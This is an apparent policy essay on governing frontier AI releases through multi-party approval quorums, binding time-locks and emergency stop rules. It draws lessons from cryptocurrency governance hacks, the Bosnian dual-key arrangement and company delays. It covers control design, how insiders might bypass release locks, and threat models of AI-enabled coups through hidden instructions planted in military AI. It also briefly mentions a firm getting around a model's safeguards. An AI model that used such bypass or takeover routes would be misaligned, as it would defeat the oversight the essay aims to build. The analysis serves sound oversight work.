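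A company also can't just ask a chatbot which releases deserve a wait. The Prime Video researchers tested this approach on code changes, using a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a system catches risky changes and falls when it raises false alarms. Their purpose-built model scored 0.846. The best general-purpose language model they tested scored 0.261, even with examples to learn from, although newer models did somewhat better than older ones.

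Selective delay is therefore best suited to a developer's small weekly updates, such as a corrected prompt or a repair to one tool. There are enough of these updates to learn from, they are easy to undo, and a 14-day wait for each would be disproportionate to the risk. A new frontier model should get the full wait whatever its predicted risk. At Meta, each part of the company can choose its own threshold based on how much risk it is willing to take. An AI developer shouldn't copy this, because a team with a launch planned for Monday would then decide whether its own update had to wait.

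## Making the rule binding, and allowing for emergencies

If the 4-of-5 rule is only written down, the chief executive in the launch example can still release the model with three approvals by telling an engineer to go ahead. The engineer would be breaking company policy, but the model would be public. Under a binding rule, the servers do not load the model until they have verified that four people have approved and the waiting period has ended.

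Approval steps for AI agents often fall short of this. *counter-sign*, a technical proposal from July 2026, describes them as improvised in practice. The clearest examples of binding rules come from cryptocurrency, where programs called smart contracts can control money directly. OpenZeppelin (2019), a security firm, audited one such program for Compound, a lending service on Ethereum. Administrators had to put any change to Compound's code in a public queue, where it waited at least two days before the program could carry it out. Nobody could shorten the wait, because the program itself held the administrator's powers. Similarly, OpenZeppelin's documentation for its own software says that a time-lock can govern money only if the time-lock holds it.

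An AI company can't copy this exactly, but it could encrypt the weights meant for its public servers and keep the key in hardware that releases it only after four approvals. OpenAI's permission service, Control Room, would be another natural place for the check. But a company that trained a model has had unencrypted copies of it, and its own staff maintain the servers, so only a law can bind a company determined to get around the lock. Getting around it would still require several engineers to tamper with production systems and keep quiet about it, which is much harder to arrange at short notice than a phone call.

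### What the system has to check

Schrock (2026) tries to define the checks precisely in *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)*. It is a draft from the company EMILIA Protocol, posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Individuals can post drafts there without the IETF's endorsement, and this one is not a standard. It covers single actions by AI agents, such as a large payment, but most of its checks would suit a model release.

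Each approver signs a hash of the exact action, so an approval for one action can't count towards another. For a release, the company would calculate the hash from the checkpoint and a list of its settings: the instructions it runs under, its tools and permissions, its misuse filters and its permitted users. Changing any of these would change the hash and void the approvals. The list should contain limits, such as "at most 10,000 users", because if it contained the current number of users, the company would need new approvals every time somebody signed up.

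The approvals must come from different people on a list fixed beforehand, and from different signing keys. Schrock checks the keys separately because one person might have registered the same key under two names. Nobody may approve their own request. In the launch example, the chief executive has one of the five votes, so if the chief executive files the request, the 4-of-5 rule requires all four remaining approvers to agree. Someone without a vote, such as the product manager, should file it instead. This is partly a formality if the chief executive gives the order, but the release still needs an outsider's approval.

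Approvals also have to expire. EP-QUORUM allows 15 minutes by default between the first signature and the last, so that an attacker who has stolen some approvals has little time to get the rest. People reading test reports need far longer, so Compound's time-lock is a better model. According to a personal blog by cursedid0l, its code lets an approved change run only once, and only in the 14 days after its delay ends. A company with a 14-day wait could similarly have approvals expire four weeks after the last signature, since by then testers may know about attacks that nobody had tried before the vote.

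The servers should count approvals again at the moment of release. If they count only when the fourth approval arrives, the head of safety's withdrawal on day six has no effect. Schrock similarly has the system that carries out the action repeat every check, because the software collecting the signatures might be faulty or malicious. If a signature is unreadable or the policy makes no sense, the system refuses the action.

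The record of all this must be protected against tampering. A common method is to include a hash of the previous entry in each log entry, so that altering an old entry breaks every later link. A company could still rewrite the whole log, so each outside approver should keep a copy of the latest hash. The log must also show what the servers loaded. *EP Architecture* (2026), a companion draft, treats a valid signature, a satisfied approval requirement and an observed effect as separate facts.

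Schrock acknowledges that a quorum can't prevent collusion if enough approvers take part, and can't prove that any of them understood what they signed. The draft suggests recording when each approver first opened the request and when they signed it, which would show if someone approved a 200-page report after 40 seconds. The draft also has a short track record. Its September version repairs a flaw in earlier ones, which claimed to prove the order in which people had signed but could accept signatures made in reverse. The repaired method has no formal proof yet, and the three programs that test it come from one team. The draft is a good checklist for designers, but it isn't a finished product.

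### Changing the rule

A company that has only three of the four approvals it needs to release a model might try to change the rule first. If three of the five approvers can lower the threshold, then three approvals are enough to release the model after one extra step. Similarly, if a change that abolishes the 14-day wait takes effect after two days, the real wait is two days. Changing the threshold, the wait or the list of approvers should therefore require at least as many approvals, including the outside ones, and at least as long a wait as the strictest release the change could affect.

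A change to the rule shouldn't apply to a release that is already waiting. Schrock handles this by having each approver sign a hash of the policy along with the action, so signatures given under one version of the policy don't count under another.

A rule can also become so strict that nobody can use or repair it. OpenZeppelin noticed that a typing error could make Compound's delay so long that the time-lock would be permanently frozen, because any change to shorten the delay would also have to wait. Compound added a maximum of 30 days. An AI company could similarly have its system reject any rule that requires more approvals than there are approvers.

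### Four failures in cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency projects run their approval rules in public, so outsiders can study their failures. These failures involve theft and faulty payments rather than judgements about dangerous models, so they are better evidence about enforcement than about how well people decide.

The Ronin network, which served the game *Axie Infinity*, required approval from five of nine keys to move money. In March 2022, thieves took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million dollar-linked coins. Ronin's *Back to Building* explains that the game's developer, Sky Mavis, held four of the keys. A separate organisation had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period in late 2021. The arrangement ended that December, but nobody revoked the permission, so breaking into one company gave the thieves all five approvals they needed.

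A check for distinct keys would have passed all five, because each was different. The more important number is how many approvals must come from outside any one organisation. Ronin's rules required one, since five approvals were needed and one organisation held four keys, but the forgotten permission reduced this to zero. Ronin's developer then planned to require eight of nine approvals, according to Fortune (2022), which would raise the number to four. For AI releases, any permission to sign for someone else, including a deputy's, should therefore expire automatically on a fixed date.

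Ronin had no proper system for tracking large outflows, and it discovered the theft only after six days, when a user couldn't withdraw money. A log of approvals does little good if nobody compares it with the models in use, so somebody outside the release team should check regularly that every model has a matching approval.

Beanstalk, another Ethereum project, lost about $77 million of its users' assets in April 2022, according to its developers' report, *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (Beanstalk Farms, 2022). Changes normally required a standard vote, but an emergency route let a two-thirds majority act after 24 hours, according to Halborn, a security company. The attacker briefly gained enough votes to use it. The 24-hour wait didn't help because it came before the deciding vote. Sigma Prime, another security company, explains that there was no delay between that vote and its execution,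 so nobody had time to object. The developers paused the system only after the money was gone.

The two main design mistakes were that the emergency route had no wait after the last approval and that it could authorise anything, including handing over the project's assets. A high approval threshold didn't make up for either.

Beanstalk's auditor also said that the code in use was different from the code it had audited. The developers disputed this, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*. If the audit report had included a hash of the code, anyone could have settled the dispute in minutes.

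Thieves stole $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in February 2025 after getting the approvals they needed. At least three people had to sign, NCC Group explains, and they thought they were approving a routine internal transfer when they were handing over control of the wallet. They hadn't checked the full details on their own signing devices, according to an expert quoted by Communications of the ACM.

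Several approvers can be honest and careful and still approve the wrong thing if they rely on the same screen. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends checking each transaction a second time on a separate, secure computer, and using a time-lock so that people can respond before money moves. The security firm cautions that it inferred some of Bybit's practices from outside the company. Because the signers gave away control without realizing it, a request that changes who controls the system should also look nothing like a routine one and never go through the same quick process.

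An outside tester may find the second check hard to carry out. If she used the model only over the internet, she never had the file and can't calculate its hash. Someone she trusts, such as an auditor with access to the servers, then has to confirm that the model she tested is the one named in the request.

Compound's failure was different because its time-lock worked as intended. On 29 September 2021, the time-lock carried out a change to how the service paid rewards in its own currency, COMP. Voters had approved the change by 729,781 votes to none, but it contained a bug that let some users claim far more than they were due.

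Any repair had to go through the same seven-day process of two days of review, three of voting and a two-day time-lock. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said that nobody could switch off the payments in the meantime, NewsBTC reported. Within hours, a volunteer proposed a temporary shutdown. The proposal passed the vote, but the volunteer cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other companies' services. The repair took effect on 8 October, nine days after the bug. Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) reported that about 163,000 COMP claimed by mistake had been returned and about 200,000 were still missing. The newsletter Tally had valued a slightly lower estimate of the loss, 190,000 COMP, at around $60 million.

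The delay made the loss worse. It also hadn't prevented the bug, because nobody noticed the error as the change went through the full process. But shortening every delay would be the wrong response, because the delay was meant to give Compound's users time to withdraw their money before a change they didn't like took effect. Compound lacked a quick way to stop the payments.

When Compound adopted the time-lock in 2019, it also created a "pause guardian" who could immediately halt new loans and three other functions, because honest administrators would otherwise have had to wait two days to deal with a serious bug. The guardian could not halt reward payments. An AI company should expect the same problem, since the next fault will probably be in something that nobody thought to include. The safest set of emergency powers for a model starts with a complete halt and adds milder options, such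 as switching off one tool.

### Why stopping should need fewer people

Requiring four approvals to stop a model would make no sense if two refusals are enough to prevent its release. In OpenAI's DNS incident, the training run continued for hours after the alarm, and requiring someone to get three colleagues' approval before stopping it is unlikely to have ended it sooner.

However, a low threshold for stopping leads to more needless shutdowns. Suppose each of five people has a 2% chance in a given month of wrongly believing that a model must stop, and a 70% chance of recognising a real emergency in time. If they judge independently, the results are as follows.

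| Approvers needed to stop the model (illustrative inputs) | Needless stop in a given month | Real emergency missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 9.6%, or about once in 10 months | 0.2% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.4%, or about once in 22 years | 3.1% |
| 4 of 5 | Almost never | 47% |

If four people had to agree to stop the model, the company would miss nearly half of all emergencies. The choice between requiring one person and requiring two is closer. If real emergencies happen in 1% of months, letting one person stop the model is better only when missing an emergency is more than about 320 times as bad as a needless stop. That may well be true of a model that could help with a biological weapon, but it probably isn't true of most faults.

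The company can change this ratio by making needless stops short. If a needless stop would otherwise last a month, and does harm in proportion to its length, limiting it to three days means that a missed emergency has to be only about 32 times as bad as the month-long stop. A reasonable rule would therefore let any one approver stop a model for 72 hours, and require a second to agree before the stop can continue. Two approvers can also block a release under the 4-of-5 rule, so the same number could keep a model off the market before and after its release. An approver whose stop lapsed shouldn't be able to order another on the same grounds.

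Once two approvers have confirmed a stop, restarting should need the full four approvals. Compound adopted a similar rule. Its guardian could at first both pause and unpause, but after OpenZeppelin's audit only the administrator could unpause, and only after the time-lock. Somebody who stole the guardian's key could still trigger a needless pause, but couldn't undo one that was protecting people.

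Shutting down a system can do harm. The shutdown proposed for Compound's rewards would have made other companies' transactions fail, and about 13% of votes went against it. Some of those voters thought reliable service mattered more than the money still at risk. A hospital or power company that has built its work around an AI model could suffer much more from a sudden halt. If an earlier approved version doesn't have the fault, switching customers to it would usually be better than shutting everything off. Compound's guardian couldn't stop users from repaying loans or withdrawing their money, except in an unusual case that the developers meant to avoid. An AI company could likewise guarantee that customers can always retrieve their data.

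The power to stop also attracts people who would profit from using it. OpenZeppelin, which audited Compound, warned that a dishonest pause guardian could make risky bets there and, if the market turned against them, halt the process that would have made them pay. An approver who owns shares in a rival AI company faces a simpler version of the same temptation. OpenZeppelin also found that a dishonest guardian might have been able to block the appointment of a successor, so Compound changed the code to let only the administrator appoint one. More recently, Compound gave a group of community members the power to cancel malicious proposals, but that power expires unless voters periodically renew it.

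None of this helps once a company has published a model's weights.

### Two keys in Bosnia

The war in Bosnia shows what can happen when two organisations must both agree to urgent action. The United Nations had a peacekeeping force, UNPROFOR, on the ground, and NATO had the aircraft. In August 1993 they adopted a "dual key" arrangement, described in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General Pursuant to General Assembly Resolution 53/35 (1998)* (1999). The UN's Secretary-General had to authorise the first use of air power. After that, UNPROFOR's commander and NATO's commander for southern Europe both had to agree to each air strike, and each needed authority from their superiors.

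NATO and the UN disagreed almost at once about the purpose of the strikes. NATO wanted to force the Bosnian Serbs to lift the siege of Sarajevo, while the UN worried about retaliation against its staff. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that Bosnian Serb forces did take UN personnel hostage to prevent strikes. UNPROFOR's commander in Bosnia also said that aid stopped moving through Serb-held territory whenever he called for strikes, and that people died as a result. By his count, 2.7 million people depended on that aid.

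Even when both key-holders approved a strike, they might still have to compromise on its targets. In November 1994 NATO wanted to disable all of Udbina airfield, from which Serb aircraft had attacked the town of Bihać. UNPROFOR insisted on hitting only the runway and leaving the aircraft alone. A week later the UN asked the countries supplying its troops whether they wanted stronger action. Of the 17 that spoke, nine supported the cautious approach and eight couldn't understand why the force wasn't doing more.

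In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces attacked Srebrenica, a UN-declared safe area. Dutch peacekeepers asked for air support on 6 July and again on 8 July, and their superiors discouraged both requests. The town fell on 11 July, and the attackers then murdered thousands of men and boys. David Harland, a UN official quoted by RFE/RL, thought that, on the face of it, withholding air strikes had contributed greatly to both the fall and the massacre. Participants at a conference of former decision-makers two decades later agreed that the "cumbersome" dual key had hampered an effective response, according to a report from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015).

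The number of keys was only partly to blame. The requests of 6 and 8 July met resistance inside the UN's own chain of command, so removing NATO's key wouldn't have helped. The threat of strikes had also worked at times, for example in February 1994, when many of the heavy weapons around Sarajevo were withdrawn or placed under UN control. But under a 2-of-2 rule every disagreement ends in inaction, which in Bosnia could lead to deaths. UNPROFOR officials believed that Serb forces in an earlier offensive had advanced on the town of Goražde in steps, pausing each time to see whether NATO would respond.

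When the parties disagree about releasing an AI model, not releasing it is usually safer, so requiring both to agree is an advantage. The same requirement is dangerous if it also applies to stopping a model. A law might let a regulator halt a model only with the developer's agreement. The developer would lose revenue from the halt and the regulator would answer for the harm, so they would have different reasons to hesitate, as NATO and the UN did. Either should be able to halt the model alone. Two signatures make sense for an air strike because it kills people and can't be undone, but a company can reverse a 72-hour pause.

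### Keeping the emergency path narrow

Some emergencies require a change to a system rather than a shutdown. Suppose that on a Saturday attackers are getting past a released model's misuse filter, and engineers have a better filter ready. If installing it requires four approvals and a new waiting period, the company must either leave the flaw open or take the model offline. After the Compound bug, Tally suggested that a fast route could have a shorter delay and a higher approval threshold. But people are hard to reach in an emergency. If each of five approvers independently has a 60% chance of answering, the chance of reaching at least four is only 34%, and the chance of reaching at least three is 68%. If each approver also has a deputy who is equally likely to answer and can act in their place, the chance of getting at least three approvals rises to 97%, assuming everyone reached approves.

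Three approvals, at least one from outside, would therefore be a reasonable requirement. The protection then has to come from limiting what those three approvers can do. Beanstalk's emergency route allowed any action. Stake DAO's *Protocol Timelock* lists only four functions that may skip its 48-hour wait: stopping new deposits, closing one part of the service, and reversing each of these. Everything else must wait, and users can always withdraw. Centrifuge's *Guardian* describes a system that divides its emergency and administrative powers between two groups. Any grant of new powers must wait 48 hours, so neither group can quickly expand its own authority.

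An emergency approval for the AI company would likewise name one action, such as replacing this filter with that one on this checkpoint, with hashes for both. It couldn't cover a new model, wider access or a change to the rule. It also couldn't cover publishing weights, because every other safeguard on the emergency path depends on the company being able to undo the action. The rule should define an emergency as serious harm that is happening or about to happen and that the action would reduce, which excludes a rival's launch.

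The approval should then expire after, say, seven days unless four of the five approvers confirm it. If they don't, the model should go offline or return to an earlier approved version without the flaw. Automatically restoring the earlier settings, as would normally make sense, would bring back the filter that attackers already know how to beat. Going offline or back to an older version also gives the company a strong reason to get the confirmation on time.

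All the approvers, including those who didn't answer, should get a notice as soon as anyone uses the emergency path. The company should disclose each use within a few days, with the reason and the names of those who approved it, though it can hold back technical details until the flaw is fixed. With the error rates used earlier, sending one change in ten through a 3-of-5 emergency path would raise the overall rate of false approval from 0.67% to about 1.2%. A company under pressure will be tempted to call more and more changes urgent, so the rule could close the path after two uses in a quarter until the full set of approvers has reviewed both.

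## What the rule costs, and the objections to it

An emergency path can limit the harm that delay causes when a model is already in use, but it can't help a company whose rivals release their models while its own waits for approval. The rule deliberately doesn't count a rival's launch as an emergency.

### Losing ground to rivals that don't wait

Anthropic's postponed training run shows how much of its lead a developer can lose by waiting alone. The company delayed the start of pre-training, the long first round of training, by six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, CEO Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its safety and security work by January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI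 model over safety concerns* reports that he called the six weeks "substantial" because the leading US developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. On those figures, six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival and about 12% to 23% of a six- to 12-month lead over Chinese developers.

The real loss could be smaller or larger than six weeks. UA.News reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, which will make up some of the time. But the company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

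Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but this is poor evidence that waiting doesn't hurt the company. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason. Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Amodei has also said that holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June 2026 probably used up much of a lead of several months.

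A shorter delay in February 2025 did little visible damage. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying a Bloomberg report, describes how Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make a biological weapon. Amodei found the decision to wait painful because he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week of tests, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

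The case for one company waiting on its own is weaker when several companies can build the same system. In the earlier example of five developers with one decision-maker each, the chance that at least one of them releases a dangerous system is 67%. That chance falls to 59% if one developer adopts the 4-of-5 rule, and to 3.3% if all five do. A company that adopts the rule alone therefore accepts the full delay but reduces the public's risk only a little. The exception is a company several months ahead of the rest, because nobody else can release an equally capable system during those months.

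How far a company falls behind its competitors also depends on what the wait blocks. If only the public release has to wait, the company loses sales, but its researchers can keep working on the next model. If training or research has to wait, it falls behind in capability. Limiting the rule to public releases would avoid that delay, but the rule would then not cover models used inside the company, which can also do harm.

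### Patients, defenders and China

Delay also affects people outside the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalled that his father had died of a disease only a few years before there was a cure. This is a serious argument against stopping AI development for years, but a weaker one against delaying a single release, because doctors and researchers still have the previous model and lose only what the new one would have added during the wait.

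Cybersecurity is more urgent. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that frontier models can find critical software flaws on a large scale, which helps defenders protect hospitals and the electricity grid. If a 14-day wait kept a model from everyone, attackers might use a flaw that the model would have helped to fix. The rule can avoid this by letting approvers give a small group of defenders access before a general release. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, cite a US government programme that gives 30 days of early access so that defenders can repair software before attackers get the same capabilities. They expect this to work much less well in biology, where people can't patch a weakness as they can in software.

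Fear of China is a better argument against long waits than against short ones. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. If every US developer waited six weeks before each large training run, the waits would use up a six-month lead by the fifth run, assuming that Chinese developers kept their present pace. A two-week wait before public release would reduce the lead far less. It might protect the lead a little, because rivals can train their own models on a released model's answers.

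The US can also restrain its competitors without hurrying its own developers. The Institute for Progress recommends closing gaps in export controls on AI chips and using talks with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability. thezvi thinks the US lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and would go further than Amodei. Neither argument shows that China would adopt an approval rule, but a delay of a few weeks doesn't require China to adopt one.

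A law could stop less careful American companies from gaining an advantage, but Congress might take years to pass one. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* notes that almost three years passed between ChatGPT's launch and California's SB 53, a fairly light transparency law. Tech Trenches found no bill text, sponsor or committee in Amodei's proposal for a speed limit.

A company that doesn't want to wait for Congress could promise to act once its rivals do. Anthropic made such a conditional pledge in June 2026, but Tech Trenches objected that the company would never have to keep it, because at least one rival would always refuse. A better compromise would be for the company to adopt the rule immediately for irreversible steps, such as publishing weights, and make only the longer waits before training depend on what rivals do. It would then fall only slightly behind its rivals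 while it waited for a law, and it would have no excuse for skipping the most important approvals.

### How anyone would know that a company had waited

If Anthropic had always expected to start training in January, it could still have announced the same six-week delay, and nobody outside could have contradicted it. Outsiders won't see the day training starts either, as Tech Trenches points out. The company's stock-market filing of 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay, is some evidence that the start did move by "more than a month", but it doesn't show how much of the delay was for safety rather than ordinary lateness.

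An auditor with access to the company's records could answer part of this. Pre-training occupies a large share of a company's computing power for weeks, so the logs should show when it began. The November date is harder to check because it was only a plan. Plans change when chips arrive late or an experiment fails, so even an honest auditor with full access might not be able to say when training would otherwise have started.

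Critics are right that outsiders can't verify Anthropic's delay, because that depends on what the company would have done otherwise. A time-lock avoids this difficulty by starting from a recorded event. If a rule requires 14 days between the last approval and the release, an auditor needs only those two dates, both of which the approval system records. The criticism therefore supports starting the wait from a recorded event, and doesn't count against mandatory waits in general.

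An auditor who reads only documents written for auditors could miss a broken rule. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept another for its own use, and he worries that a company could write risk reports that satisfy the law without revealing much. Logs that engineers use every day are harder to fake, because a false entry would also mislead the company's own staff.

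Checking a foreign developer is much harder. A US auditor can't inspect a Chinese data centre, and an international agreement on waiting periods would have little force if neither side could tell whether the other was training. The Institute for Progress proposes that government and industry build one fully verifiable data centre and test sites for verification hardware, and that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor computing. These are plans for prototypes, so for now an approval rule is practical only within one country or a group of friendly ones.

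### Preventing a power grab, or helping one

Approval rules may also protect against a small group using AI to seize control of a country, a danger Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn of in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Traditional coups need many conspirators, any of whom may refuse or talk. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a company executive and a few trusted researchers might seize power without them if they had unrestricted, unsupervised access to the next model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that insiders could plant hidden instructions in AI systems that control a country's military.

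Requiring outside approval means such a group needs the cooperation of people it didn't choose. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) applies this to a possible US government project to build advanced AI. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or refuse new training runs and wider permissions for existing systems. The officials running the project then couldn't expand a system's powers on their own.

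The rule has to cover use inside the company to have this effect. Fist and Khan observe that AI companies appear to use their best models for weeks or months before releasing them to the public. If approvers controlled only the public release, a long wait would give a few insiders more time with capabilities that nobody else had, which would make a power grab easier.

The approvers could also be untrustworthy. A reader's comment under *AI-enabled coups* raises the possibility, without predicting it, that leaders who fear a coup might put their allies in charge of supervising AI companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, makes a similar objection to Amodei's proposed law. Freedom Bunker reports that he calls the regulator the law's single point of failure, because Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but says nothing about the officials who could shut it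 down.

The US government has already used its power over AI releases in a way that worries supporters of regulation. In *Check Before Launch*, a paper for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) describes the government's export control order of 12 June 2026, which in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. The government didn't act against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable. It later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or what had changed.

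Anthropic had recently fallen out with the Department of War, and the government published no evidence that would rule out a political motive for the order, though Sexton doesn't show that there was one. An official with a sole veto can punish one company or favour another and leave much the same record as an honest safety decision would.

Under a 4-of-5 rule, a government institute with one vote can't stop a release alone, but it can make wrong decisions more common. With the illustrative error rates used earlier, if it refuses everything, the share of safe systems blocked rises from 8.1% to 34%, because the other four approvers must then all approve. If it approves everything, the share of unsafe systems that pass rises from 0.67% to 2.7%.

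Spreading the votes more widely reduces the damage. Under a 5-of-7 rule, one approver who always refuses raises the share of safe systems stopped from 2.6% to 11%. This works only if the government can't put pressure on the other approvers. A testing organisation that needs a government licence or contract may vote as the institute does, and together they can block any release under a 4-of-5 rule.

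A quorum therefore addresses the fear of one powerful regulator, as long as the regulator has no other way to stop a model. The Fable 5 order was issued under export law, and a company's approval rule wouldn't have prevented it. A statute that created a quorum would also have to limit when the government could use its other powers over releases, with an exception for real emergencies.

### Rules that suit the largest companies

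In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Clark and Amodei sincerely believed in the danger.

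He may be right, but a sincere company can still benefit from a rule that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that leading companies could use a temporary advantage to shape regulation and make their position permanent. If reviewing a model under the rule cost $5 million, OpenAI would take in that much in just over an hour at its reported revenue in August 2026. A start-up that had raised $50 million would spend a tenth of its money on one review.

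Anthropic's own lobbying doesn't fit well with the accusation that it planned to crush smaller rivals under expensive rules. In October 2026 Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state safety rules, though a policy lead at the company soon promised to revise that part. The bill was much weaker than what Amodei proposed in public six weeks later. This suggests that Anthropic wanted to protect itself from strict rules, which is reasonable to criticise.

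The best way to protect smaller companies is to base the rule on what a model can do and the review fees on a company's revenue. Exempting every small company, as Amodei's proposed speed limit does, would be simpler, but a small company may one day build a dangerous model cheaply. Neither approach resolves part of Le Pogam's complaint, which is that a law aimed at the leading companies gives them the most reason to help draft it.

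### Who answers for a wrong decision

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he objects that Amodei is proposing to set the pace of a race his own company is winning, and he asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

A voluntary quorum is only a partial answer. If the company chooses the outside approvers, it still decides who may stop it, and if a separate body appoints them, somebody has to choose that body. Excellent testers can estimate the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to decide how much of that risk everyone else should accept. An elected legislature has a much better claim to decide that. It could set the acceptable level of risk and how approvers are appointed, and leave approvers to judge whether a particular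 model meets the standard. Until a legislature does so, a company can at least publish the standard its approvers apply, so that people can challenge it.

If a quorum approves a model that does serious harm, each of the four approvers can blame the other three. This makes it hard to hold anyone responsible and may have made all of them less careful beforehand. If external approvers were protected from lawsuits over honest votes, and their approval also protected the developer, injured people would have nobody to sue.

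The developer should therefore remain liable. Amodei takes this position on his own proposed law. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he says a company that complies with AI legislation should still have to pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. A court could treat four approvals as evidence, but not proof, that the developer was careful. They would be weak evidence if the developer had withheld a worrying test result from the people who signed.

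An approver should also answer to the body that appointed her. That body could remove her for failing to read the evidence or hiding a conflict of interest, but not for a vote it disliked. Otherwise it could control releases by threatening to replace her.

### What other remedies do that a quorum doesn't

Some critics would prefer a different remedy. Most of the alternatives could work alongside a quorum, and each covers something a quorum does not.

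| Remedy | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Compensates victims, including for harms that nobody thought to test for | Acts after the harm |
| Licensing of developers | Lets the state stop an unsafe company from operating | Gives one regulator great power |
| Mandatory vetting (Sexton) | Binds every company that releases a frontier model in the US | Can be slow or politicised |
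| Conditional pacing (Institute for Progress) | Limits dangerous AI research across the industry | Needs thresholds that nobody has yet set |
| Ban on AI beyond human control (Common Dreams) | Removes the need to judge such systems one at a time | Someone must still decide which systems it covers |

Liability needs no approval process and doesn't delay deployment. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, even where regulators haven't written a rule. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little extra to deter a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed the company's assets. Proving what caused the harm may also take years. Amodei and thezvi both think liability is necessary but not enough by itself.

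Sexton's proposal is the closest to an approval quorum, because someone would have to decide before launch whether a model was safe to release. One possible judge is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests models, which could use classified intelligence that a private approver might never see. Sexton would also give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure early access to models and put a time limit on any decision to block one. The time limit protects companies from a refusal that nobody ever reviews, but, like the FDA's deadlines, it works badly if the agency is overworked.

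CAISI would be very overworked on its present budget of $15 million a year. If five developers each released a frontier model every 48 days, as Anthropic recently did, CAISI would have to vet about 38 models a year with less than $400,000 for each, even if it did nothing else. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year, and the Institute for Progress wants at least $84 million. Either budget would allow more than $2 million per model. Without such an increase, mandatory vetting would probably mean long queues or superficial checks.

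The alternative judges in Sexton's paper are private auditors licensed by the government. They might work faster and be harder for a president to influence, but the companies they audit would pay them, so they might approve too easily. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, such an auditor would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model, even during development, so one political appointee would still make the final decision.

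Separate release decisions don't control the speed of the whole industry. Five approvers at one company could find each new model acceptable and still have no say over how quickly the next ones arrived. The Institute for Progress has a plan to address that speed. The first step would be to identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move computing power and staff from that research into safety work or new uses for existing models. The plan also includes protection against cyberattacks and disease, which would help even if a dangerous model got out.

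These benefits depend on preparation that has barely begun, and the Institute describes its 23 recommendations as preparatory. It doesn't propose a slowdown now, partly because evidence that automation is speeding up AI progress is still mixed. A company deciding on a release next month can ask two outsiders to vote on it, but it can't rely on the threshold, which doesn't exist yet.

The bills before Congress don't fill that gap either. Sexton points out that neither the FRONTIER Act nor the draft Great American AI Act requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before its public release. Either bill could require this decision by adding a quorum with outside seats for CAISI and a licensed auditor.

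## A worked release, and how to test whether the rule operates

A law or a company policy could set up a quorum in a few lines, but those lines would leave some choices to the approvers. The release in this example is invented, including every vote and test result. The company from the launch example has adopted the 4-of-5 rule, with three insiders, two outsiders and a 14-day wait after the fourth approval, and now wants to release its next model. Day 0 is the day the wait starts, so the four weeks of testing begin on day −28.

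### Before the wait

On day −28 the product manager, who has no vote, files the request. The model is good at finding flaws in software and comes with a coding tool that customers can leave running overnight. The company delayed filing by a week to finish fine-tuning, because otherwise the outsiders would have tested a version that it was not going to release.

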